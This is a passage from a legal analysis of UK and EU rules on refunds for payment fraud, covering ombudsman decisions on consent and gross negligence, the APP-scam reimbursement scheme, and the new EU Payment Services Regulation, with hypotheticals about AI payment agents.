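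Other fraudsters gave customers a false explanation for the amount on the screen. Mr S, in *DRN-6295824* (2026), thought he was buying a cheap flight over the telephone. The fraudster told him that a request for £891.99 was a "clearance code" and that he should press accept. A Monzo customer in *DRN-5746584* (2025) was selling things on an online marketplace when a message asked her to verify her card. It warned her that the verification might look like a purchase and would include a randomly generated number. The number was £299, and she approved it twice. Neither customer got a refund, because the screens had made clear that they were approving payments. Mr S received only £100, for how Santander handled his attempt to dispute the payments with the merchants.

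Mr S argued that he had not given informed consent. The ombudsman in his case, Helen Sutcliffe, replied that the regulations use an objective test, which doesn't require the customer to be fully aware of the details. A payment usually still counts as authorised when the customer was deceived about its purpose, or even its amount. In *DRN-5171622* (2025), Mr T remembered approving a single payment of £25 for a transit visa, but four payments totalling just over £3,300 left his Revolut account. Revolut's records showed that he had confirmed each one on a screen that named the merchant and the amount, and the ombudsman held that all four were authorised.

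In all these cases the bank's own request was accurate, and someone else deceived the customer. The decisions therefore support a bank whose app displays the real payee and amount, even if an AI agent has told the user something different. They give much less support to an agent provider whose own software misdescribed the payment in its request, for example as "pay the usual supplier", because the ombudsmen repeatedly relied on the clarity of the bank's screen.

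### Authentication and consent

The ombudsmen usually start by checking authentication, meaning whether the payment was made with the right credentials, such as a card number and a fingerprint. But authentication does not by itself prove consent. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* require consent in the agreed form, so the ombudsmen next check the account terms for the steps the customer had to complete. If the terms are vague, the ombudsmen work out what steps the payment would have needed in practice. If somebody else completed those steps, they ask whether the customer had given that person permission.

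Mr D's complaint against Monzo, in *DRN-5871662* (2025), is an example of authentication without consent. He gave his card details to book a hotel online, but pressed "Decline" in the app when he saw that the total was higher than the price he had first seen. That payment failed. The merchant then submitted his details again, and the second payment went through without a prompt in the app.

Although the card number, expiry date, security code and billing address were all correct, the ombudsman held the second payment unauthorised because Mr D had withdrawn his consent to the first and had not consented to another. The website's unclear terms also did not show that he had let the hotel keep his card details and charge the card later. Monzo had to refund him, even though it may have done nothing wrong and he still owed the money under the booking contract.

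The decision in Mr D's case helps the user in case 4, who approves a payment to the supplier's account and finds that the agent has sent the money to a different one, because it held that permission for one payment did not extend to another, even for the same merchant's booking and on the same card. But everyone agreed that Mr D had pressed "Decline". In *DRN-5294464* (2025), a Starling customer said that she had pressed "Reject", while the bank's records showed that someone had pressed "Approve" on her registered phone. The ombudsman believed the records because the payments could not have gone through without that approval and there was no evidence that anyone had broken into Starling's systems. The user in case 4 would need a record of both what the screen displayed and which button they pressed, and the agent provider may be the only one who has it.

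### Whether one tap is enough

An older Financial Ombudsman Service decision, *DRN-2538127* from 2021, took a more generous view of what a customer must do before a payment counts as authorised. Mr J had paid through PayPal for tickets that never arrived. He searched online for PayPal's phone number and reached a fraudster, who offered him a refund. Mr J gave his Monzo card details and, as far as he could remember, confirmed something in the app because he needed to do so to get the money. Two payments totalling £89.71 left his account.

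Monzo argued that Mr J authorised the payments by confirming them in the app. The ombudsman, Emma Szkolar, disagreed because confirming was "just one step" in paying online. The fraudster had entered the card details on the merchant's website and returned there to finish the purchase. Mr J had had no dealings with the merchant, and since he expected to receive money, he hadn't permitted anyone to spend his. She decided that the payments were unauthorised and ordered Monzo to refund them with interest and pay him £75 for his distress. She did not describe the wording of the screen he had seen.

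Nearly five years later, a different ombudsman rejected a similar complaint against the same bank. In *DRN-5318344*, a caller persuaded Miss N that her account was at risk because she shared a Wi-Fi connection with her sister. She gave him her card details and then accepted what she thought were refunds. Five payments went out. The app indicated that the largest, for £1,875.76, was a payment. Miss N had asked the caller why money was leaving her account, and he told her it was a refund. The ombudsman decided that Monzo had asked her clearly whether she approved and could reasonably take her answer as consent.

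Miss N had more warning than Mr J, and the evidence about her screen was better, but the ombudsmen also reasoned differently. Szkolar treated the tap as one part of an incomplete procedure, while the later ombudsman treated it as a statement to the bank, which could rely on it even though the fraudster had completed the other steps. A single decision from 2021 is not enough to prove that the service changed its policy, though the decisions on Mr R, Mr S and Mr T all follow the later approach.

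Revolut's terms made the difficulty with that approach especially clear in *DRN-5583292*, a case about a £1,497 payment in February 2025. The terms provided only that customers could consent by using their card. The ombudsman accepted that Mrs F hadn't used her card or meant to let the fraudster use it. She thought she was stopping fraud on her Amazon account. She would probably have won on Szkolar's reasoning, but she lost because, by pressing "confirm" on a screen that named the merchant and the amount, she had represented to Revolut that she consented.

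This is hard to reconcile with a regulation that recognises consent only in the agreed form. But the ombudsman was deciding whether Revolut had acted fairly in treating the payment as authorised, and so could give more weight to what the bank reasonably believed. The reasoning resembles apparent authority, where a customer is bound by the impression they gave. A court would have to apply the regulations and might not reach the same result. Starling didn't need this argument against its customer, because its terms stated that approving a payment in the app authorises the bank to process it.

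### Passcodes, selfies and blocked cards

Customers do better when the step they were tricked into taking did not refer to a particular payment. Sutcliffe ordered Revolut to refund Mrs B £5,623.31 in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5080638*, a few months before she refused Mr S a refund. A caller who claimed to be from the Financial Conduct Authority had kept Mrs B on the phone for about seven hours. Fraudsters used her card details and a one-time passcode to set up Apple Pay on their own device and made 13 payments with it. Revolut blocked her card twice. Mrs B reactivated it the first time and sent selfies to prove her identity the second time.

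Revolut argued that by doing all this she had allowed the fraudsters to pay. Sutcliffe found that Mrs B thought she was protecting her account and didn't understand that anyone was setting up Apple Pay. When she unblocked the card, she was not responding to a request to approve any of the later payments. Mitchell, who decided against Mr R, also ordered Revolut to refund £6,000 in *DRN-5401876* (2025). Revolut had blocked a payment and asked the customer, Mr B, whether he had made it. He answered "no", but then unblocked his card because the caller had convinced him that the bank could not recover any money while the card was blocked.

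The same two ombudsmen decided for some customers and against others, so their sympathy for victims can't by itself explain the outcomes. The customer's beliefs mattered in Mrs B's case but not in Mr R's, because Mr R completed the approval himself, which was enough under the formal test. Mrs B did not make the payments, so Revolut needed to show that she had let somebody else make them, and she could hardly have permitted payments she knew nothing about.

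A customer who knows they are approving some payment is in a weaker position. In *DRN-5703742* (2025), Mr G wanted to buy flights for £546.03 and read out a passcode over the phone. The fraudster used it to make a payment of around £1,400 to a different merchant. Mitchell thought that Santander's message had probably given the true amount and the merchant's name. Mr G had shared the code to approve a payment, so she held that he had authorised this one. Santander agreed to refund a separate £875 payment that had gone through without a passcode.

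If a user approves a payment only in the AI agent's window and the agent completes the bank's procedure, the user's position is closer to Mr G's or Mrs B's than to Mr R's. The bank would have to rely on the permission the user gave the agent, and the user's beliefs would help to show how far that permission went. Mr G's case suggests that a user who knew £4,000 was leaving the account could still be held to a payment that went to the wrong payee. But Mr G probably had a message showing the right details, while a user who saw only "pay the usual supplier" did not.

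The decisions on Apple Pay are not entirely consistent. Miss N's four smaller payments went through Apple Pay, which she had set up by entering her PIN. The ombudsman found that she had authorised these too, partly because she had used Apple Pay before and ought to have known what it was for. Sutcliffe, by contrast, had asked what Mrs B actually understood. Whether a customer ought to have known something is a question of negligence, which the regulations treat separately from authorisation.

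### When carelessness costs the refund

A customer can still bear the loss after establishing that they did not consent to a payment. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6261371* (2026), Mr H, the director of a small company, took a call from someone posing as his bank, Arbuthnot Latham. The caller asked for a passcode, supposedly to get into the company's account and secure it. Mr H read out the code without reading the whole message it came in, although even the preview stated that the code was for authorising a purchase and that he should not share it. The fraudster used the code to spend £7,000.

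The ombudsman held that the payment was unauthorised because Mr H did not understand that he was letting anyone spend money. He also found Mr H grossly negligent, so the company had to bear the loss. The caller had first phoned the day before and said that the suspicious payments had already been stopped, which gave Mr H little reason to hurry. The bank had warned him about sharing passcodes only a few weeks earlier. The investigator had recommended a full refund on the same facts.

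Sutcliffe thought Mrs B was careless too, but she was under heavy pressure from a caller who knew her card details. In *DRN-5669884* (2025), a customer of Kroo Bank had probably shared a passcode with someone who knew personal information about her and referred to a genuine text message from the bank. The code came at the start of the message, so she could have read it out without taking in the rest. Kroo supplied neither its account terms nor technical evidence of how the payments were made, and it gave no clear reason for holding her liable. Szkolar, again the ombudsman, ordered a refund.

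The regulations don't define gross negligence. Braithwaite explains that ombudsmen often borrow the phrase "serious disregard of or indifference to an obvious risk" from a 1997 commercial case. Later cases developing the idea mostly concern contracts between large businesses. In one, Nigeria sued JP Morgan over payments of around a billion dollars, under a contract that made the bank liable only for gross negligence. The judge required mistakes that were shocking, even "jaw-dropping". The bank had notice of a possible fraud and did not act on it, but she thought the risk was too slim for this to be gross negligence. Comparing this with Mr H's unread text message is a little uncomfortable, although his risk was much more obvious.

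The rule requires "gross" negligence because consumer groups objected to a draft of the British banks' voluntary code of 1992, which would have made customers liable for some card losses if they had merely been negligent. The final version required gross negligence and made the card issuer prove it. This protection helps only customers whose payments are unauthorised, so when Mr S told the ombudsman that he hadn't been grossly negligent, she did not need to decide whether he was right. A fairly careful customer who taps "authorise" under a false impression can therefore lose everything, while a more careless one who reads out a passcode may get a full refund, usually with interest at 8% a year, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Unauthorised transactions and identity theft*.

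### European courts

The UK regulations come from EU directives, and courts in the EU apply almost the same provisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union has insisted that national law may not add to or depart from the directives' liability rules. But Braithwaite notes that the court has avoided defining gross negligence by a customer, because the directives leave the assessment of negligence to national law.

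In August 2025 the Court of Justice came closer to the subject in *Veracash*, a French case about a customer who reported a series of cash withdrawals almost two months after they began. The court held that a customer who reports late, but within 13 months, loses the refund only if the delay was deliberate or grossly negligent, and only for the losses the delay caused. The ruling usefully limits what banks can refuse to pay, but nobody had tricked the customer into approving anything.

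France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, decided a case much more like Mr R's in October 2024. A fraudster telephoned a BNP Paribas customer from what appeared to be his bank adviser's number. At the caller's request, the customer used his security credentials to approve what he believed was the re-registration of people he already paid. Transfers of €54,500 left his account. The court upheld a finding that he had not been grossly negligent, because the displayed number had led him to trust the caller and be less vigilant, and the bank had to refund him. An English ombudsman who found that he had approved the transfers on a clear screen would have treated them as authorised, without considering whether he had been careless.

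The French court also repeated in April 2025 that a bank must prove proper authentication, and the other points that regulation 75 covers in the UK, before it can rely on a customer's gross negligence. The bank must prove this even if the customer admits answering a fraudulent message.

In January 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a bank may use authentication records as prima facie evidence that a customer authorised an online transfer, but only if it shows that its security system was practically impossible to defeat at the time, was properly used and was working correctly. The customer can then counter this evidence with facts that make misuse by somebody else a serious possibility. The court refused to allow a similar inference about gross negligence. A correctly used passcode does not show that the customer was careless with it, so the bank has to prove what the customer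 did wrong.

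## The UK rules that make banks reimburse deceived customers

A caller tricked Mr R, the Santander customer, into approving two card payments. If the caller had instead persuaded him to make two ordinary transfers to another UK account after 7 October 2024, Mr R could have claimed the money back under the reimbursement requirement, even though he would still have authorised the payments.

The scheme does not change the legal meaning of consent. Its main legal text, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Requirement 1* (2024), defines authorisation in almost the same way as regulation 67, and only authorised payments qualify for reimbursement. A bank that carries out a deceived customer's order has therefore done what *Philipp* requires, but must still repay the customer. The customer doesn't need to show that the bank missed warning signs, which was the argument Mrs Philipp lost.

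### From a complaint to a statute

In September 2016 the consumer organisation Which? made a super-complaint to the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees UK payment systems. A super-complaint is a formal complaint from a consumer body that a regulator must answer within 90 days. Which? argued that people tricked into making bank transfers had far less protection than people who paid by card, and that banks had little financial reason to stop the scams because their customers bore the losses. The regulator agreed that banks should do more but declined to make them liable. Banks and consumer groups negotiated a voluntary scheme instead.

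This scheme, the Contingent Reimbursement Model Code, began in May 2019. Banks that signed it promised to refund victims who had taken reasonable care. They could refuse a customer who had ignored an effective warning, or who had no reasonable basis for believing that the payee was genuine. The Code didn't apply to firms that hadn't signed it. City A.M.'s *Banks to reimburse up to £415,000 per APP fraud claim, regulator confirms* (2023) mentions concerns that a victim's chances of a refund depended partly on which bank they used. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023), victims got back 66% of their losses in cases that firms reported under the Code.

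In November 2021 the Treasury announced that it would change the law to let the regulator compel banks to reimburse victims. Parliament went further in section 72 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which obliged the regulator to require reimbursement for payments made "subsequent to fraud or dishonesty" through Faster Payments, the system that carries most UK bank transfers. The regulator first proposed to start on 2 April 2024, but settled on 7 October after payment firms said they needed six to 12 months from seeing the final policy to train staff and build systems. The Bank of England introduced very similar rules on the same day for CHAPS, which people use for large payments such as house purchases.

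The regulator required Pay.UK, the not-for-profit company that operates Faster Payments, to write the duty to reimburse into the system's rules, and directed payment firms to follow those rules. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), firms had until 9 April 2025 to add the right to reimbursement to their customers' contracts so that customers could enforce it in court.

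### Which payments qualify

Under *Specific Requirement 1*, an APP scam must involve someone using fraud or dishonesty to "manipulate, deceive or persuade" a consumer into sending money to an account the consumer does not control. The money must also have gone to someone the consumer did not intend to pay, or for a purpose the consumer did not intend. Both accounts must be in the UK. "Consumer" includes individuals, charities with an annual income below £1 million, and businesses with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million.

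The user in the £4,000 invoice example would qualify in case 1, where a fraudster dictates false bank details over the telephone. The user probably also qualifies in case 2, where the fraudster sends the AI agent a false invoice, if the user approved the payment. The false invoice led the user to pay the wrong person, and the definition does not require direct contact between the fraudster and the user.

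The scheme applies only if a person acted dishonestly, so the user in case 3, where the agent guesses the payee, gets nothing from it unless somebody at the agent provider was dishonest. They lose the same £4,000 as in case 2. If the payment in case 4 was unauthorised, the scheme does not apply, but the user's own bank owes them a refund under regulation 76.

The regulator has also explained how the scheme treats payments made by someone other than the customer. If a customer hands control of an account to a fraudster, the scheme does not cover payments the fraudster makes, although those payments may count as unauthorised. If an accountant or lawyer sends a payment for a client, the scheme can cover it, provided the client "personally authorised" the order. An AI agent that asks for approval before every payment resembles an accountant whose client has approved the transfer.

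It is less clear whether the reimbursement rules cover the small business in the RUSI commentary, which lets its agent settle invoices below £1,000 without asking. *Specific Requirement 1* allows consent to a series of payments, so the owner could argue that the standing permission covered the payment to the fraudster. The bank might reply that the owner did not personally authorise that payment, but the owner could then claim for an unauthorised payment. Because the two sets of rules define consent in nearly the same way, the bank would struggle to argue that the owner had consented under the unauthorised-payment rules but not under the reimbursement rules.

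### From the report to the refund

Suppose the user in case 1 discovers the fraud when the real supplier asks to be paid. The user reports it to the sending firm, which can refuse any claim made more than 13 months after the last payment in the scam. The sending firm must alert the receiving firm within two hours, since some of the money may still be in the fraudster's account. The receiving firm can offer evidence, but the sending firm alone decides the claim.

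The sending firm normally has five business days to decide and pay. It can pause this period while it waits for information it needs to assess the claim, for example from the customer or the receiving firm. It can pause as often as necessary, but it must close the claim by the end of the 35th business day, about seven weeks after the report, and explain its decision in writing.

Once the sending firm has reimbursed the customer, it can recover half of that money from the receiving firm, which has five business days to pay. The Payment Systems Regulator wanted receiving firms to share the cost because they provide the accounts that fraudsters use, and it thought they needed a stronger financial incentive to detect fraud. Fraudsters often move the money on through several accounts, but the regulator's *Policy clarifications* explains that only the victim's own payment counts, so the firm that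 received that payment has to contribute and firms further along the chain do not.

A customer whose claim fails can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If an ombudsman orders the sending firm to pay, that firm normally bears the whole amount, because the receiving firm's duty to contribute ends when the sending firm closes the claim. This gives the sending firm a reason to accept good claims, though perhaps not a very strong one. Accepting a £3,900 claim costs it £1,950, while refusing costs it £3,900 if the customer complains and wins, and nothing if the customer gives up. Ignoring fees, interest and regulatory penalties, the firm can expect refusing to cost less unless it thinks the customer is more likely than not to complain and win.

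### Two claims in numbers

The sending firm may deduct an excess of up to £100 from each claim, and it does not have to repay more than £85,000 per claim. *Specific Requirement 1* applies the cap first, then subtracts the excess. A customer who loses £100,000 can therefore receive as little as £84,900. If the firm subtracted the excess first, £99,900 would remain and the customer would receive the full £85,000.

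The sending firm may waive the excess, but it then bears the whole £100 itself, because the receiving firm's share is calculated as if the customer had paid it. If the customer is vulnerable, the sending firm may not deduct an excess, and the two firms split the full amount equally.

| Amount lost | What the sending firm does | Customer bears | Sending firm bears | Receiving firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
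| £4,000 | Deducts £100 | £100 | £1,950 | £1,950 |
| £4,000 | Waives the excess | £0 | £2,050 | £1,950 |
| £4,000 | Cannot deduct an excess (vulnerable customer) | £0 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| £100,000 | Deducts £100 | £15,100 | £42,450 | £42,450 |
| £100,000 | Waives the excess | £15,000 | £42,550 | £42,450 |
| £100,000 | Cannot deduct an excess (vulnerable customer) | £15,000 | £42,500 | £42,500 |
| £100,000 | Voluntarily repays everything | £0 | £57,550 | £42,450 |

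The cap covers all the payments in a scam combined, and it applies to vulnerable customers too. Even if Mrs Philipp had sent her £700,000 to UK accounts after the reimbursement rules took effect, her bank would have had to repay only about an eighth of it.

If the receiving firm recovers some of the money after the customer has had their refund, the two firms split it, and the customer receives more only after each firm has got back what it contributed. If the receiving firm recovers £20,000 of the £100,000, for example, each firm takes £10,000 and the customer is still £15,100 short. The customer can try to get the rest by complaining to the ombudsman about either firm's conduct, but they would have to show that the firm had treated them unfairly.

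### What the customer has to do

A firm can refuse to reimburse a customer who was party to the fraud. Otherwise, once it has established that a timely claim concerns an APP scam, its only ground for refusing is the consumer standard of caution. This standard requires the customer to consider warnings and other interventions, report the scam promptly, answer reasonable questions about the claim, and agree to involve the police.

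A customer who breaches one of these duties loses the refund only if the firm proves that the breach was grossly negligent. The firm cannot use its terms and conditions to shift this burden of proof or add duties. The Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023) defines gross negligence as a "significant degree of carelessness". The regulator's slides for an industry meeting, *PSR APP Scams engagement Session 5* (2024), quote with approval the Financial Conduct Authority's slightly stricter phrase, "a very significant degree of carelessness". Braithwaite regards gross negligence as the most important practical limit on banks' liability for disputed payments, and argues that regulators should rethink their reliance on it.

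Only the duty about interventions applies before the customer pays. An intervention can come from the sending firm, the police or the National Crime Agency, and must convey how likely the payment is to be a scam. The regulator expects it to be specific to the customer, the transaction and the type of scam. A standard warning shown with most payments doesn't count, nor does advice on a public website. The police officer who told the Philipps that someone was defrauding them came much closer to what the regulator expects.

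The customer must take the intervention into account but does not have to obey it. Some payment firms wanted customers to be required to follow their warnings, while consumer groups considered warnings ineffective and wanted them to play no part. Under the regulator's compromise, a customer who goes ahead after a warning is not automatically grossly negligent. The firm has to consider how specific and certain the warning was, how complex the scam was, and whether the customer was under the fraudster's influence. It should also consider whether it should have stopped the payment itself.

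The standard contains no general duty to read messages or payment screens carefully, unlike the rules on unauthorised payments, under which Mr H's company lost its refund because he had not read a text message. A user who approves "pay the usual supplier" without looking at the account number has breached none of the four duties, unless there was also a specific warning. Many banks now check whether the payee's name matches the name on the account. A message about a mismatch is specific to the payment, but it is debatable whether it tells the customer how likely a scam is.

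AI agents could make this duty harder to apply. A warning from the agent itself does not count, because it doesn't come from the sending firm or the authorities. If the bank sends a warning but the agent completes the bank's procedure without passing it on, the user can hardly have disregarded it. The regulator expects firms to actively bring written warnings to the customer's attention, which suggests that showing one to the customer's software would not be enough.

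The remaining duties apply after the scam:

- Customers should report a scam promptly once they know or suspect that it has happened. Going to the police first is not gross negligence, and the firm cannot count delays that its own reporting system caused.
- Customers should answer questions that are necessary and proportionate to the claim. The firm may not use questions to wear them down, and it should allow for emotional or psychological reasons for silence.
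- Customers should let the firm report the scam to the police, or report it themselves if the firm asks. A refusal can count against them, but the firm must consider the reasons for it, such as fear.

The standard of caution does not apply to a vulnerable customer whose vulnerability had a "material impact" on their ability to protect themselves from the scam. The regulator uses the Financial Conduct Authority's definition of a vulnerable consumer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. The vulnerability can be temporary, and the firm has to examine how it contributed to the particular scam. A customer who has fallen for several similar scams may be vulnerable or careless, and the regulator warns firms not to mistake one for the other.

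### What the scheme leaves out

The scheme excludes international payments because it operates through the rules of two domestic payment systems and covers only accounts held in the UK. The account holders can be anywhere, so a UK account belonging to a fraudster abroad is covered. Braithwaite cites figures from the trade body UK Finance showing that the value of fraud involving international payments rose by 93% between 2023 and 2024. UK Finance suggested that the scheme might be driving this increase, although it was in force for less than three months of that period.

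In many scams, the victim sends money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, buys cryptocurrency and transfers it to the fraudster. Neither step qualifies for reimbursement. The victim controls the account that receives the payment to the exchange, and the transfer to the fraudster goes through a payment system the rules don't cover.

Transfers between a customer's own accounts don't qualify for reimbursement, because the customer still has the money. If the customer then sends it from the second account to a fraudster's UK account, that payment can qualify, and the firm that holds the second account has to handle the claim. The test is whether the customer can access the receiving account and make payments from it, not whether it is in their name. A fraudster therefore can't defeat a claim by opening an account in the victim's name and keeping control of it.

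The scheme also excludes civil disputes, such as a customer's complaint that a legitimate builder did poor work. The regulator reasons that nobody deceived the customer in these disputes and that the customer already has rights under consumer law. A payment for an unlawful purpose does not qualify either.

A company with nine employees can claim for £4,000 lost to a false invoice, but one with 12 cannot. The Payment Systems Regulator largely copied this limit and others from the rules on who can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. It also left out credit unions, municipal banks and national savings banks, whose customers can generally send money only to accounts they have nominated in advance. In 2022 only three credit unions received payments from reported scams, with 41 payments worth about £17,000 in total, according to the regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment scams*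 (2023). The regulator thought compliance would cost too much relative to such small losses.

### Objections before the launch

Many payment firms predicted moral hazard, meaning that customers would take less care if they expected a refund. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud PS23/3 Annex 3* (2023) reports that they objected particularly to the gross negligence threshold, which they considered too high and too imprecise to apply. The regulator replied that it saw no credible alternative that would give firms enough reason to prevent scams, and it relied on the excess to keep customers careful.

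The excess is a fairly weak answer to moral hazard, because a customer sending £50,000 has no more to lose from it than one sending £500. The regulator conceded that other kinds of excess, which could have included a percentage of the loss, would deal with moral hazard better, but it preferred a fixed sum that was easy to understand and cost victims less. Most respondents to its consultation objected to making the excess optional, and some predicted that competition would push it to zero. But the regulator did not want to stop firms from being as generous as they already were. TSB, for example, had its own refund guarantee.

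Consumer groups opposed any excess. The regulator estimated that a £100 excess would leave up to 32% of cases without a refund, although these made up less than 1% of the money lost. A £250 excess would have excluded more than half of all cases. The regulator admitted that fraudsters might turn to scams worth less than £100, but argued that firms would still have some reason to prevent them because they could not charge the excess to vulnerable customers.

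In its response on the standard of caution, Which? argued that a firm should be able to refuse a refund only if the firm had met its own obligations and the customer's lapse had contributed significantly to the scam. The regulator did not go this far. Three of the four duties concern what the customer does after discovering the scam, when it is too late for a lapse to have helped cause it. Payment firms thought "caution" was the wrong word for these duties, but the regulator answered that the term could cover everything a customer does until the firm decides the claim.

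UK Finance complained that payment firms would bear all the liability, with none falling on the platforms that fraudsters use to find victims, according to Foot Anstey's *PSR publishes APP scams Reimbursement Policy Statement*. The regulator planned to look into collecting and publishing data on where scams originate, including on social media and telephone networks, to draw attention to the riskiest platforms. Publishing the data would put some pressure on those platforms, but payment firms would still have to reimburse customers.

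The cap on reimbursement was the most contentious part of the rules. The regulator had proposed unlimited reimbursement in September 2022, but smaller payment firms warned that a few very large claims could bankrupt them. In December 2023 the regulator set a cap of £415,000, then the Financial Ombudsman Service's maximum award for a single complaint. It judged the risk to small firms to be low and said they could reduce it by limiting the size of transfers and freezing suspicious ones. It also warned that a much lower cap would lead victims to seek the rest of their money through the ombudsman.

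In September 2024, a month before the launch, the Payment Systems Regulator proposed cutting the cap to £85,000. Its *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) gives the reasons. Firms had continued to warn that the scheme could make some of them insolvent and deter investors, which might reduce competition and innovation. A review of recent cases found that 99.8% were below £85,000 and that the lower cap would still cover about 90% of the money lost. The figure was also familiar to customers as the UK's deposit protection limit at the time.

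In its submission, *PSR consultation on Faster Payments APP scams*, Which? called the proposal to lower the £415,000 cap a "significant U-turn" and said the regulator had not justified it well. The consultation lasted two weeks and drew 147 responses, 100 of them from individual consumers. In total, 120 respondents supported keeping the cap, but organisations were evenly split, with 20 on each side. The regulator went ahead, arguing that the lower cap would protect almost all victims without endangering firms or delaying the launch.

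The percentages are correct but make the cut in the cap look smaller than it was for those affected. If 99.8% of cases fall below the cap and the scheme covers 90% of the money, then the other 0.2% of victims bear the remaining 10% of all losses. Someone who lost £415,000 would have borne at most £100 under the earlier cap but bears at least £330,000 under the present one.

### The move to the Financial Conduct Authority

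The Payment Systems Regulator will probably not run the scheme much longer. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish the regulator and transfer most of its work to the Financial Conduct Authority. The government confirmed in *A Streamlined Approach to Payment Systems Regulation* (2026) that the existing reimbursement requirements would also transfer, and that the Financial Conduct Authority would then decide on its own approach. According to a Payment Systems Regulator announcement, the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in May 2026, would make the transfer while preserving the substance and scope of the regulator's functions.

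The regulator commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the scheme. On the scheme's first anniversary, the Payment Systems Regulator (2025) said it would consider reviewing parts of the policy once it had the results. It had already promised to reconsider the cap as part of the evaluation, and again if the deposit protection limit changed. Section 72 requires a reimbursement scheme but does not fix the cap, the excess or the standard of caution. The regulator set all three, so the Financial Conduct Authority could presumably change them without a new Act of Parliament.

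## Rules in the European Union, the United States, Singapore and Australia

When a fraudster tricks a UK customer into making a domestic bank transfer, the customer usually gets most of the money back, even if the bank did nothing wrong. The other four jurisdictions have no rule that broad. The EU is about to guarantee refunds for scams in which the fraudster impersonates the customer's bank. US law mainly protects customers when someone else sends the payment. Singapore's scheme leaves out payments that customers made themselves, and Australia makes companies pay if they broke a duty to prevent scams.

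### Manipulated consent in EU law

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, has almost the same refund rules as the UK regulations based on it, except that the customer's share of a loss is normally limited to €50 instead of £35. A customer who authorised a transfer because of a lie has no right to a refund. The directive does not specify whether a lie can be serious enough to undo the authorisation, so national courts have had to decide.

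A new Payment Services Regulation will replace these rules and apply directly in every member state. Its final compromise text is the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). In recital 79, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, the legislators acknowledge that fraudsters who manipulate their victims have blurred the line between authorised and unauthorised payments. They add that a customer may have authorised a payment on "manipulated premises affecting the integrity of the consent", and that courts should consider the circumstances when they classify it.

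A deceived customer could argue from this recital that their payment was unauthorised. Article 55 gives the argument some support. It requires a bank to invite the customer to explain the events leading up to a disputed payment before concluding that they authorised it, which suggests that authorisation depends on more than the formal steps of approval.

But those events can also show who carried out the steps, and the rest of the text favours the bank. Article 59, which creates the new refund for bank impersonation, describes the payments it covers as "fraudulent authorised payment transactions". If manipulation made a payment unauthorised, the customer would already be entitled to a refund under Article 56, and Article 59 would be almost pointless. The recital also rejects a refund for every fraudulent payment because it would cost payment firms too much and might make customers less vigilant.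 Recitals can help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, so most deceived customers will probably still count as having authorised their payments.

Article 49 is more useful to customers when someone else started the payment. It treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the customer's consent, including by using security credentials obtained by fraud. Mr R, who approved two card payments in his Santander app, could argue that the fraudster had initiated them. The bank would answer that his approval was consent, and the article does not settle which argument would succeed.

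### The refund for bank impersonation

Under Article 59, a bank must refund a consumer whom a fraudster manipulated into paying by pretending to be that bank. The rule applies only if the fraudster used a communication channel attributed to the bank, such as its telephone number, email address or app, or a copy of its website. It may therefore not cover a caller who claims to be from the bank but uses an unrelated mobile number.

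The consumer must notify the bank without undue delay after discovering the fraud and report it to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or to justify a refusal. It can refuse only if it proves that the consumer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. Before refusing, it must ask the consumer what happened, and it cannot treat a failure to reply alone as proof.

Recital 82 lists factors for deciding whether a customer was grossly negligent, including how new and complex the fraud was, whether the customer had fallen for the same type before, and, for a new type, whether the payment firm had given customers the warnings it was required to give. Its example of gross negligence is keeping a payment card's credentials beside the card, where a thief can easily read them.

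Within its narrow scope, this refund is more generous than the UK's. Article 59 has no £85,000 cap or £100 excess, and it is not limited to domestic transfers. But it would not have helped Mrs Philipp, because the fraudster in her case claimed to work for a regulator. It also does not help someone who pays a fraudster posing as a supplier, relative or investment adviser. The European Parliament had wanted to cover impersonation of other public and private bodies too, but the final text covers only impersonation of the consumer's own payment firm.

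Two other provisions could help such a customer, and both cover businesses as well as consumers. Article 50 requires payment firms to check that the payee's name matches the account number before any credit transfer. If a firm fails to check properly and the transfer goes wrong as a result, Article 57 entitles the payer to a refund. Banks in the euro area have had to check euro transfers this way since October 2025, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). These provisions don't help a customer who sees a mismatch warning and pays anyway.

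Article 83 requires both the sending and the receiving firm to monitor each payment for fraud. If the sending firm cannot give the payer evidence that both did so, it must refund the payment, even if the payer was grossly negligent, unless the payer acted fraudulently. The article could become important in disputes about authorised payments, but the sending firm only has to show that the monitoring took place, not that it worked. A bank with an automated system and good records should usually be able to do that.

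The regulation also requires delays meant to slow fraudsters down. If a customer raises a spending limit remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours by default, and the same delay applies when someone activates the bank's app on a new device. Customers can shorten or switch off the delay, but that change is also delayed.

### What online platforms will owe

Many scams begin with an advertisement or a fake website. Under Article 78 of the new regulation, a hosting provider that knows about illegal content and doesn't remove it promptly must compensate the bank for refunds it pays because of that content. Article 59a requires banks to notify hosting providers of fraudulent content, so a provider that ignores a notice will find it hard to deny that it knew about the content.

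Under Article 78, a platform that leaves a scam page up after such a notice has to compensate the bank only for refunds under Articles 56 and 59. If the page is a fake bank login where a consumer enters their password, and a fraudster then takes €4,000, the bank refunds the consumer and the platform has to repay the bank. If the page instead advertises a fake investment and the consumer sends the €4,000 personally, the bank owes no refund under either article. The platform then has nothing to repay, and the consumer bears the loss even though the platform was just as careless.

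The regulation deals with investment advertisements mainly through prevention. Very large platforms and search engines must ask anyone who advertises a regulated financial service for proof of authorisation, make their best efforts to check it, and refuse the advertisement if they get none. Telecom companies must take measures against faked caller numbers. In December 2026, the European Commission also accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026).

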